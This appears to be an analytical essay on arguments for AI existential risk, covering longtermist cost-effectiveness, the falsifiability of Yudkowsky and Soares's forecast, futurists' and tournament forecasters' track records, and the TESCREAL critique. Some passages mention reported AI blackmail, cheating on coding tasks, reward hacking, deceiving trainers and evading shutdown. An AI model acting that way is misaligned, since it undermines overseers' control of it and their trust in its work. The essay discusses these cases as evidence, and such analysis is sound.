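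However, longtermists do not have to be confident that the risk will soon fall almost to zero. A 1% chance that it will is enough for an expected future of about 10¹⁴ lives, and Bostrom's project then saves an expected one million lives. The arithmetic is correct, but nearly all the value comes from that 1%, which is a guess about the next billion years, so the critics' original objection applies again.

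Constant risk weakens Greaves and MacAskill's case for AI safety less, because they assume the money reduces risk by more. The first three rows of the table are their own results. The next two keep their assumptions about AI but change whose lives count.

| Lives at stake | Expected lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 1 million |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 100 |
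| 10¹¹ (ten billion lives a century, with a constant 10% risk) | 0.1 |
| 8 billion (only people now alive) | 0.008 |
| Bednets, for comparison | 0.025 |

If the risk stays constant, spending on AI safety still does four times as much good as spending on bednets. But if $1 billion would prevent only 0.1% of catastrophes instead of 1%, bednets do more good. Once the stakes are no longer astronomical, evidence about what the money achieves decides which is better.

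### Expected value under deep uncertainty

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk, criticised their field's methods in *Democratising Risk* (2021). As Grba reports, they object that its scholars prioritise AI risk over dangers backed by much more data, although experts strongly disagree about whether concern about AI has an empirical basis. They also want the field to learn from other kinds of risk assessment and to make its policy advice more democratic.

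Their criticism matters most under deep uncertainty, when people cannot agree on the probabilities or even list the possible outcomes, because an expected-value calculation needs both. Greaves and MacAskill accept that someone could choose numbers that defeat their argument. If there are 10¹⁴ future lives, a 0.001% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 0.001% chance that $1 billion would prevent it, $100 saves only 0.001 lives on average. They call this combination of numbers unreasonable, but acknowledge that the matter is contentious.

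People may also be wrong about whether an action helps or harms. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages who try to improve the far future by spreading Christianity, perhaps violently, because they have no idea how important science will become. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can allow for possibilities they have not thought of and still act on their best estimates. They also think it is too pessimistic to assume that AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

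Being slightly more likely to help than to harm may not be enough, though. Suppose $1 billion has a 51% chance of reducing the risk and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected benefit is then a fiftieth of what it would be if success were certain. On the main estimate, $100 would still save 20 billion lives in expectation, but with constant risk it would save only 0.002, less than a tenth of what the same amount spent on bednets would save.

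### Does the case need tiny probabilities?

Most people who worry about AI do not think the danger is remote. Carlsmith's estimate rose from 5% to more than 10%, and Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5%. Critics can dispute how people reach such numbers, but 5% is far higher than the probability that a stranger who claims to have magic powers is telling the truth.

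The chance that a particular contribution prevents the catastrophe is much smaller. Greaves and MacAskill think a society can act on a 1-in-100,000 chance of success without fanaticism, since people wear a helmet to reduce the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride. But if $1 billion buys that chance, a $10,000 donation buys a 1-in-10-billion chance, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that few ordinary decisions depend on such odds. Nobody calls voters fanatics for casting a vote that is unlikely to decide an election, but everyone knows that votes together determine the winner. Donors to AI safety have much weaker evidence that their combined efforts will work.

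The case for reducing the risk can also rest on people now alive. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if only they are counted, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the world's six billion people, which makes preventing it very important but not an overriding priority. In the table, AI safety saves fewer living people than bednets do at the cautious 0.1% risk. At 5%, it saves 0.4 lives per $100, or 16 times as many as bednets. When only living people are counted, the comparison therefore depends on the probability of catastrophe, as the critics say it should.

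According to *A case against strong longtermism*, a post on the EA Forum, Lifland has argued that reducing existential risk is not much more effective than the best ways of helping people today if future generations do not count. The post replies that strong longtermism is distinctive because it justifies large spending on very small reductions in risk. If only people now alive count, $1 billion has to reduce the risk by about 1 in 32,000 to do as much good as spending the money on bednets, but a reduction of 1 in 4 billion billion is enough if 10²⁴ future lives are at stake.

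Some philosophers defend fanaticism, or at least argue that avoiding it has serious drawbacks. Greaves and MacAskill describe an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas about a series of gambles. Suppose the first saves 1,000 people for certain, and each later gamble has 99% of the previous one's chance of success but saves ten times as many people. Each step looks like an improvement. After about 2,750 steps the chance of success is one in a trillion, and someone who accepted every step has become a fanatic. Anyone who stops must at some point refuse a slightly lower chance of success, no matter how many more people it could save. Greaves and MacAskill think research on the question is too young to settle it, but suspect that the drawbacks of avoiding fanaticism may be too great. They tentatively conclude that the worry does not undermine strong longtermism, though they list it among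 the most plausible ways their case could fail. The argument about gambles also doesn't support any particular estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.

The charge about stakes applies to people who doubt forecasts of AI timelines and catastrophe but still put AI first because so many future lives might depend on it. Kokotajlo and Cotra based their timelines on trends in AI and computing, and the number of future lives at stake has no bearing on their dates or on Carlsmith's estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

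In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety recorded in 2025, Thorstad said that movements such as effective altruism had moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, from saving lives at $5,000 each to AI safety. By the host's count, all AI safety funding in 2024 came to about $180 million, so "billions" looks too high. But at $5,000 per life, $180 million would save 36,000 people. A donor who gives AI a 5% chance of killing everyone can defend spending that money on AI safety for the sake of people now alive, if the work is as effective as Greaves and MacAskill assume. A donor who puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 has to count future lives as well, and needs some reason to expect that humanity will stay safe long enough for those people to live.

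## Can the forecasts fail, and how have past ones scored?

A donor who acts on a 5% chance of catastrophe needs a reason to trust the people who supplied the figure. Forecasters usually earn that trust by making predictions that could turn out wrong and letting others check them. Critics say that some of the communities' forecasts can't be tested and that those that have been tested did badly. They mostly make the first criticism of predictions of doom and the second of predicted dates.

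Even a forecast with a deadline usually turns out more or less accurate, rather than simply right or wrong. Suppose one person gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and another gives 10%. If AGI arrives by then, the first person gave the outcome five times as much probability as the second. If it doesn't, the second gave the outcome 1.8 times as much probability as the first (90% against 50%). Neither result would refute either forecast, but a long list of such forecasts can show whose judgement is better.

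### Predicting the end without the path

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the forecast in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) cannot be falsified. They have a stake in the dispute because they founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and, as they note at the start, their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.

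The book argues that AI trained by anything like current methods will acquire preferences very different from human ones and, once it is more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, whose results, such as the human taste for ice cream, would have been hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues ask what the theory predicts about the weaker systems people can already observe, and they find almost no such predictions in the book. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an example of a hostile superintelligence.

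Its online appendix does list six kinds of evidence, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and antisemitic outbursts by the chatbot Grok. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory of "alien drives" predicts such cases. Barnett and colleagues answer that all three behaviors are distinctly human.

Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to chatbots' friendly behaviour, because companies train them until they sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes this without specific evidence. Their comparison leaves out the training. If an employer had rewarded the co-worker thousands of times for handing out cookies, another batch would be weaker evidence of the co-worker's motives.

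However, people who treat misbehaviour as evidence for alien drives must treat its absence as evidence against such drives. Suppose someone gives the theory an 80% chance of being true, thinks next year's tests have an even chance of revealing serious misbehaviour, and would raise the estimate to 90% if they did. If the tests find none, that person must lower the estimate to 70%, because the two possible estimates must average to the current 80%. Yudkowsky and Soares could largely answer the charge by stating in advance which results would lower their estimate, and by how much.

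"Unfalsifiable" is too strong a word for the theory even on the essay's own evidence. Barnett and colleagues write that the theory would most naturally predict AIs caught plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely if ever observe, and that the six cases fit human drives better than alien ones. If they are right, some evidence already counts against the theory. Their more careful complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated neither language models nor how easily companies would get them to act friendly, and afterwards said their theory had been compatible with both.

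The book's introduction answers in general terms by distinguishing "hard calls" from "easy calls". Quirk's review, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, praises the passage and quotes its examples. Someone who buys one lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, though nobody knows which numbers will be drawn, and an ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can trace its every molecule.

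These examples show that a prediction can be sound even when nobody can predict the steps that lead to the outcome. But people trust the ice prediction because physicists have tested thermodynamics on many other things, and the lottery prediction because they can count the tickets. Defenders on LessWrong add that a chess player who cannot predict a strong program's moves can still predict losing to it. That confidence also comes from a record of past games. It assumes two sides, fixed rules and an opponent playing to win, and critics dispute whether the situation with AI will have any of these features.

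A good theory of how something will end usually also predicts some of what happens before then. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky on the way. An exception is Leonardo da Vinci, who could infer from birds that people might one day build flying machines, without knowing how or when. A similar inference from human brains supports the claim that superintelligence is possible, and perhaps that it could be dangerous, but it can't show that extinction is nearly certain.

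In the EA Forum discussion of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, a commenter objected that some dangers will appear only in very capable systems, so timely warnings must rely partly on logical argument. The commenter could already describe how an AI might deceive its trainers, even if current models could not carry out the plan, and added that when researchers produce such behaviour in a laboratory, people dismiss it as artificial. Critics who do this should say what evidence they would accept. But an argument that a danger could arise does not show how likely it is.

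MIRI's supporters sometimes say it foresaw that AI would find unintended ways to earn reward. One commenter in the same discussion replied that researchers had seen this before MIRI existed. In a 1998 paper, an AI that earned reward for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal rode in circles, because nobody had penalised it for riding away again. In a 2004 experiment, a Lego robot that earned reward for staying on a track drove back and forth along one stretch. These cases show that MIRI's prediction was not new, but they also make its worry more credible, because the problem is old and recurs in very different systems.

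The two sides disagree about something that researchers can observe. Yudkowsky and Soares believe engineers will get only one try, because methods tested only on weaker systems must work on the first AI able to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect a long series of intermediate systems that can resist control in some situations and not in others. They compare these systems to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. People would then see failures and correct them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Each new generation of AI partly tests whether corrections that worked on the last one still work. Yudkowsky and Soares can always reply that the final step is different, but the charge that nobody can test their theory in time is hardest to answer on that point.

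Bets could also test people's confidence, but winnings are worthless to someone who is dead or living in unlimited abundance. So two commenters in the discussion considered a bet in which the believer in short timelines receives cash now and repays more later if the world still looks normal. The sceptic calculated that if investments would otherwise grow by 7.5% a year for nine years, and the chance of repayment is 75%, the believer has to repay about 2.6 times the original sum. The terms of such a bet depend on trust between strangers as well as beliefs about AI.

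The criticism that forecasts can't be tested applies much better to the book than to most timelines. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Cotra all publish dates or probabilities that others can score. Yudkowsky has been reluctant to do so. He wrote in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that he considered naming particular years harmful to clear thinking, though he had named several when he was younger.

### Checking Yudkowsky's early predictions

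In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) reviewed six cases in which he thought Yudkowsky had been dramatic and overconfident. Yudkowsky had recently begun to say that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that newcomers were adopting this view because Yudkowsky held it. He recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments but giving his probabilities no more weight than those of other intelligent people who had thought about the subject for a long time. He admitted that he had deliberately chosen bad predictions, and he estimated about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something.

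Yudkowsky's original words matter, because some of his dates were estimates and others were plans.

| Written | Claim by Yudkowsky or his institute | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Transformative nanotechnology will arrive by 2010 | Personal guess |
| 1999 | Self-improving AI will take off in 2020, and nanotechnological war will come before 2015 | "Most realistic estimate" |
| 2000 | Build a self-improving AI by 2010, or preferably by 2005 | Target |
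| 2001 | The institute's AI will surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Guess that depended on funding |

All of these dates have passed. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast is the clearest miss and the most similar to his present view. He thought that deliberate misuse of nanotechnology was virtually certain and could destroy the planet, so he wanted to build superintelligence first.

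Yudkowsky's 2010 date was a target. In the introduction to *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that he was "not projecting the course of the future, but describing how to change it". He called 2010 the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies and denied that it was the most likely date. When he announced the plan on 1 January 2000, he also made the date conditional on starting soon. Scoring 2010 as a failed forecast on the basis of these texts misreads them.

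The 2001 statement is a forecast, and it was wrong even at the late end of its range, so Garfinkel is right that Yudkowsky once held short timelines that failed. But Garfinkel quotes the range without the next sentence, in which Yudkowsky calls it only a guess and heavily dependent on funding, so the passage does not show great confidence in a date. In a mailing-list message from early 2001, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky explained how his outlook had changed. He had cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude, and nanotechnology had advanced faster than he expected. He had also stopped asking how absurd it was to imagine collecting a pension, and started asking when he had to do things if he wanted to do them before the singularity. That last change was in how he planned, and is not evidence of when the singularity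 will come.

He was more confident about how to build AI, and his record on that is worse. *The Plan to Singularity* calls for a great deal of brilliant original programming and rejects the idea that a self-improving AI needs only a few simple principles plus a lot of hardware or knowledge. Today's leading systems come from fairly general training methods applied with enormous amounts of hardware and data, which is much closer to what he rejected. But the plan also describes source code as the natural domain of AI and predicts that AI would first prove useful as a programming tool. Programmers have since been among AI's earliest heavy users.

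Garfinkel's next case is Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson about whether AI would improve suddenly. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement, with a few deep insights and little computing power, building an AI that would rewrite itself and soon transform the world. Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated knowledge, and Garfinkel thinks later progress fits Hanson's view better. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to enter human knowledge by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

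Two details of Garfinkel's account need correcting. He dates the debate to 2008, but the passage about the basement is on page 436 of the collected exchanges between Hanson and Yudkowsky, and that page appears to belong to the transcript of a live debate in 2011. Garfinkel also writes that Yudkowsky thought economic output could plausibly rise by twenty factors of ten in not much more than a week. As Garfinkel's footnote shows, Hanson supplied the figure, and Yudkowsky answered that it did not sound right except for the last stage, after the AI had nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expected some years of work before a critical point. His forecast was still extreme, but much less so than the one in Garfinkel's main text.

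Garfinkel's next two cases are disputes about arguments. He thinks the arguments for AI risk in the early 2010s relied heavily on a sudden takeoff and had too many gaps to justify Yudkowsky's credence of around 50% in doom. He also thinks Yudkowsky overrated arguments that advanced AI must behave like a consistent maximiser of some goal. People who accept these arguments won't count either case as a mistake, and no event has settled the disputes. In his final case, Garfinkel says Yudkowsky had not publicly taken this mixed record into account.

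Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the worst predictions. On his website, Yudkowsky calls everything he dated 2002 or earlier completely obsolete. This is a good reason to expect him to avoid some old errors, but they remain part of his record. Garfinkel looked for an explanation of what Yudkowsky had learned about predicting disasters from the failed nanotechnology forecast and did not find one. Defenders point to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, in which Yudkowsky mocks his 1999 estimates and says that almost nobody in his circles at the time gave probabilities instead of single dates.

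In the LessWrong discussion of the review, a reader asked why Garfinkel had published a selection he knew to be unrepresentative. Garfinkel had explained in the review that he did so because Yudkowsky already had a high reputation and often drew attention to his own successes. Readers can't tell from a selection of misses how often a forecaster is right, though it can show that he is fallible.

Other commenters disagreed about what a track record should be used for. One argued that a person who opens up a new subject will make more mistakes than someone who makes no bold claims, and that people should defer to Yudkowsky about which ideas to take seriously while discounting his confidence. If he is 90% sure of the claims behind a research project and everyone else is 10% sure, someone who halves his figure to 45%, then gives it 30% of the weight and the others' figure 70%, ends up at 20.5%.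 That is only about twice the 10% they would have held without him, and the commenter thought a factor of two rarely changes a funding decision.

Another commenter replied that the factor is often much larger. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, work to prevent extinction by a pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000, but if the chance is below 50%, that work keeps more than half its value. Someone choosing whether to work on AI or pandemics therefore needs to know whether Yudkowsky's probabilities are accurate, however original his ideas are.

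One of Yudkowsky's later forecasts did better. He and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wanted to test their disagreement about sudden progress, but they struggled to find near-term questions on which they differed because both expected existing trends to continue for a while. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the probability that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at 8%, and recorded Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores. This is a small point in Yudkowsky's favour, since he had given the outcome at least twice the probability Christiano did.

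### Did earlier futurists do any better?

Yudkowsky's supporters also give him credit for expecting AGI within a lifetime when most experts dismissed the idea, but he was not the first to expect it. In 1993 the science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010) kept those dates. His forecast can still succeed, but it will clearly have failed if 2030 passes without a superhuman intelligence. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, set an earlier deadline when he predicted in 1995 that complete molecular assemblers would exist by 2026.

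Karnofsky tried to examine such records more systematically in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* (2022). He was answering the objection that long-range forecasts are worthless because past ones failed. He had commissioned the research group Arb to collect and score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He considered Asimov's record quite impressive, Clarke's weaker and Heinlein's poor. He concluded that the evidence did not justify dismissing long-range forecasts, though he did not claim it showed they were reliable.

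The programmer Dan Luu reached a harsher verdict the same year in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He took well-known futurists from a Wikipedia list, to avoid choosing them for their successes or failures, and found that all those he scored had done badly. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had rated 86% of his own predictions for 2009 as correct or essentially correct, but Luu found that about 7% of the Kurzweil predictions he checked had come true. Luu also thought the scoring behind Karnofsky's conclusion was much too generous.

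Much of this gap comes from how strictly people score the predictions. If a writer predicts that most people will talk to their computers by a certain year, a generous scorer accepts the existence of voice assistants as success, while a strict one asks how many people use them as their main way of working. Generous scoring rewards vague predictions, since they are the easiest to defend afterwards. Luu found that forecasters with detailed knowledge of a field and careful reasoning did better than futurists who extended one grand trend across everything. He picked those better forecasters from memory, which weakens that part of his comparison. Neither survey is much evidence about AI timelines, since most of the predictions were about other things and few came with probabilities.

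### Kokotajlo's two stories

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests largely on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story he published on LessWrong in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He expected chatbots to become popular and to reason through problems in steps. He also foresaw training runs that cost $100 million and American controls on chip exports. He was less accurate about politics, expecting AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological territories much more completely than they have.

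This is a good record for a five-year story, and few of his contemporaries left one as detailed. It is hard to score because the story makes dozens of connected claims without probabilities, and a reader can give more weight to the hits or to the misses. Selection is another problem, since people pay attention to the story because it did well. Many others wrote about the same years, and the most accurate forecaster in a large group will look skilled even if he was partly lucky.

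*AI 2027* is easier to score because it contains more numbers. The AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with events and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure it later revised upwards. At 65%, the 23 months from publication to the superhuman coder in March 2027 become about 35, so the coder would arrive in March 2028. The authors presented the scenario as faster than their median forecasts, so a somewhat slower pace is roughly what they should have expected, although a reader who treated 2027 as a firm prediction would call it a failure.

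The group graded its own forecasts and chose which measures to combine, so an outsider might get a different percentage. The figure also covers only the story's first months, which mostly extend existing trends, so it does not test the later forecast of an intelligence explosion.

### When the dates move

Kokotajlo and Lifland also changed their median forecasts for AGI. Critics suspect that the predicted date of catastrophe slips each time it comes near. The table shows how many years away Kokotajlo and Lifland thought AGI was at different times, calculated from the medians that the AI Futures Project lists.

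| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's expected wait | Lifland's expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8 years | 39 years |
| 2022 | 4½ years (December) | 28 years (July) |
| Around the start of 2025 | 2½ years | 7½ years |
| April 2025 | 3 years | 6 years |
| January 2026 | 5 years | 9 years |

Both men changed their estimates of the wait. Until early 2025 it shortened by much more than a year for each year that passed, and during the rest of 2025 it lengthened. Kokotajlo made his largest change in 2020. His implied median was about 2050 at the start of that year, and by November he gave a 50% chance that a "point of no return" would come by 2030. That forecast may be impossible to score, since people could pass such a point without noticing.

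The AI Futures Project also records reasons for some of the changes. Lifland moved his forecast from 2060 to 2050 in 2022, partly because he had badly underestimated progress on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge. He moved it from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, after the corrections to the timelines model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and then to 2035 after seeing early results from the new model. Kokotajlo said he moved his to the end of 2029 partly because of a conversation with another forecaster. In November 2025 he wrote that events were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*.

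This retreat was real, though some newspapers exaggerated it. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project replied that it had never been confident of 2027 and still believed AGI might come soon.

A forecast date for AGI should move slightly later as time passes without it arriving. Suppose someone spreads the probability of AGI's arrival evenly over the next 20 years, so the median is 10 years away. If two years pass without AGI, 18 remain and the new median is 9 years away, a year later than the original date. The passage of time alone would therefore explain only a few months of the two-and-a-half-year shift in Kokotajlo's median. The rest came from evidence that progress was slower than he had expected or from changes in how he interpreted the evidence.

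Many other people changed their minds in the same period. Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalled that short timelines spread through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared. By the end of the year, timelines were even longer than they had been before those models. He asked whether the swing was due to evidence or partly to mood.

Then, in April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecasts to earlier dates in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimated that AI's time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months.

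Changes in both directions count in the authors' favour, because anyone who only wanted to protect a prediction would have little reason to publish reversals. But they also make the forecasts hard to plan around. A person who relied on Kokotajlo's median in January 2025 would have had to add more than three years to it within twelve months, and then take some of that time off again. His medians are useful as a record of how a well-informed person reacted to each year's evidence, but a difference of two or three years between one forecast and the next is weak evidence of when AGI will come.

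### The sceptics' own record

Sceptics rarely publish forecasts that anyone can score. The best exception is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Karger and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams and then compared them with other teams' forecasts, and they could revise them at each stage. They also wrote down their reasons, and the organisers paid for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

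The institute hoped that months of discussion would bring the two groups closer together, but it mostly did not. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute's researchers scored questions whose answers had since become known. The table shows some of the long-range forecasts beside the results for AI.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
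|---|---|---|
| Median chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Median chance of human extinction by 2100 from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Median chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.1% | 12% |
| Average chance given to the actual results on four AI questions | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| Chance given to olympiad gold for an AI by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Median year expected for that gold medal | 2035 | 2030 |

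The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI, and the superforecasters, who were more sceptical, did worse. Compared with the superforecasters, the experts gave the actual result on the olympiad question almost four times as much probability, and Yudkowsky gave it about seven times as much. The superforecasters had good records on other subjects. They usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust modestly, which works well when a field changes slowly.

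Four questions about AI are too few for a firm conclusion, particularly since a general burst of progress would affect all of them. Across all the questions the institute could score, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. But critics who use the communities' failed predictions from around 2000 as evidence of bias should accept that the failures on these four questions are evidence of bias in the other direction. They are more recent, they came with explicit probabilities, and nobody chose them afterwards to make the sceptics look bad.

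### Why discussion did not close the gap

The institute then tried a more intensive approach. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and had them read, talk and forecast together over eight weeks in 2023. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

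The two groups understood each other's arguments reasonably well and largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave it a 90% chance of existing by 2100, and the worried group 88%. Their forecasts were also much closer for the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the worried group 40%. Such outcomes included extinction and large, lasting declines in human population or well-being.

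Much of the disagreement was therefore about how quickly powerful AI would become uncontrollable and how well people would respond. The sceptics expected change to be slow enough for societies to adapt, and thought the extraordinary claim of extinction within decades needed stronger evidence. The worried group started from the fact that a species more intelligent than humans would be new, and asked for evidence that people could control it.

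Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The most useful question was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. Even the answer to this was expected to close only a small part of the gap. Most of the disagreement came from general views about how the world changes, which a few years of news were unlikely to alter.

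By 2026, superforecasters no longer expected AGI later than experts did. In April and May, the institute asked both groups about AGI, which it defined strictly as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most members of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming they would, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

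These dates are much later than Kokotajlo's or Lifland's, partly because the test is stricter. They may also repeat the error of 2022. The institute itself says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to expect somewhat earlier dates, but AI can exceed benchmark forecasts and still take decades to outdo good professionals in every occupation on the list.

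### From the next few years to the end of the century

Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, doubts that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range questions. Forecasters improve by predicting, checking the result and adjusting, but they can't check a forecast about 2060 for decades. Practising on past events, with the answers hidden, is an imperfect substitute. Short-range work may also teach forecasters to expect too little change over thirty years, because they can win many tournaments by assuming that little usually changes in six months.

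The tournament's results partly support this doubt. The institute found no clear relation between how accurate participants were on the near-term questions and how much long-term risk they predicted, so the results help little in deciding between 0.38% and 3%.

The near-term results are evidence about timelines, because a forecast of AGI in 2050 implies some rate of progress along the way. If AI keeps reaching milestones years before a group expects, that group's later dates deserve less trust. The same is true for people who expect AGI in 2030 and see progress run at two-thirds of the pace they described.

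These results bear much less on extinction. The sceptics in the follow-up study already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of existing by 2100. If they became certain of this and changed nothing else, their estimate of catastrophe would rise by a ninth, from 0.12% to about 0.13%. An earlier arrival might raise it further, but we can't tell from the olympiad result by how much. Yudkowsky's better forecast on the same question is also not evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

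To test that claim before the end, forecasters on both sides would have to make predictions about control: whether stronger models become easier or harder to supervise, how often they evade restrictions, and whether developers' fixes last. The participants' question about an AI that copies itself and avoids shutdown was of this kind and has a 2030 deadline.

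## Explaining the forecasts by ideology, money and insularity

Tests of whether people can control stronger AI will take years to give results. Until then, outsiders have to decide how far to trust the forecasters' judgement. To decide, many critics look at where the forecasts come from. They point to an ideology, the donors and companies that pay for it, and a small community whose members mostly listen to one another.

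Rejecting a claim because of its origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, since a biased person may still be right. But bias reduces how much listeners can learn from what a person says. Suppose a forecaster has an 80% chance of announcing that AGI is near if it is, and a 40% chance if it isn't. His announcement should double a listener's odds that AGI is near. If pressure from friends and donors makes the chance 80% in both cases, the listener learns nothing from the announcement.

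A forecaster's alleged motives are therefore some reason to doubt a judgement that outsiders cannot check, such as the 45% probability Lifland gave to a superexponential curve, but no reason to doubt evidence they can check, such as METR's measurements.

### Seven movements under one name

Gebru and Torres give the best-known account of this kind in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in *First Monday* in 2024. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation from 2023, Torres explains that the two coined the term because, while drafting the paper, they kept having to list every movement each influential person belonged to.

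| Movement | Central idea | Some people and groups the paper links to it |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to transcend human limits | Julian Huxley, Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit | Max More, the Extropy Institute |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring a break in human history | Kurzweil, Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism | Humanity's successors should spread through space and remake the universe | Ben Goertzel |
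| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Yudkowsky, Alexander |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do the most good | MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | Shaping the far future is a key moral priority | Bostrom, MacAskill, Greaves |

Jaiswal (2025), in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports that Gebru and Torres's paper draws on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. The paper's main historical claim is that transhumanism connects the bundle to eugenics. Early eugenicists wanted to improve humanity over many generations by controlling who had children. Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Genetic engineering later made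 it conceivable to improve people within a single generation, which Gebru and Torres call second-wave eugenics. Supporters of such enhancement answer that they want individuals to choose it freely, whereas the older movement was authoritarian.

Gebru and Torres think the old prejudices also survived. Globaia's digest of the paper lists some of their evidence. In 1996, leading figures on the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence. A 2002 paper by Bostrom included "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people will have more children, among existential risks, though he thought other developments would overtake such a slow process. The Centre for Effective Altruism once tested a scoring system that, according to Cremer, deducted points from candidates with an IQ of 100 and gave points only for IQs above 120.

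This evidence is relevant to whether people should trust these movements with power, but it doesn't make any date for AGI more or less likely, except perhaps by casting doubt on the forecasters' idea of intelligence. If they inherited from IQ testing the belief that intelligence is a single quantity, and that more of it always brings more power, they may have built an error into the argument for an intelligence explosion. But Mitchell and Thorstad attack that assumption directly, and their objections would be just as good if no eugenicist had ever held it. Forecasts that extend METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks, also depend little on the assumption.

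The paper's evidence of overlap is stronger. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, took part in the Extropian movement and helped found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Yudkowsky was an active Extropian in the 1990s. Gebru says members of the different movements go to the same conferences. The paper names eight current and former billionaires, among them Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Dustin Moskovitz and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, who subscribe to one of the ideologies or to a similar vision of the future. It estimates that they have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. Donors have spent far less than that on AI safety, so most of the money must have gone elsewhere.

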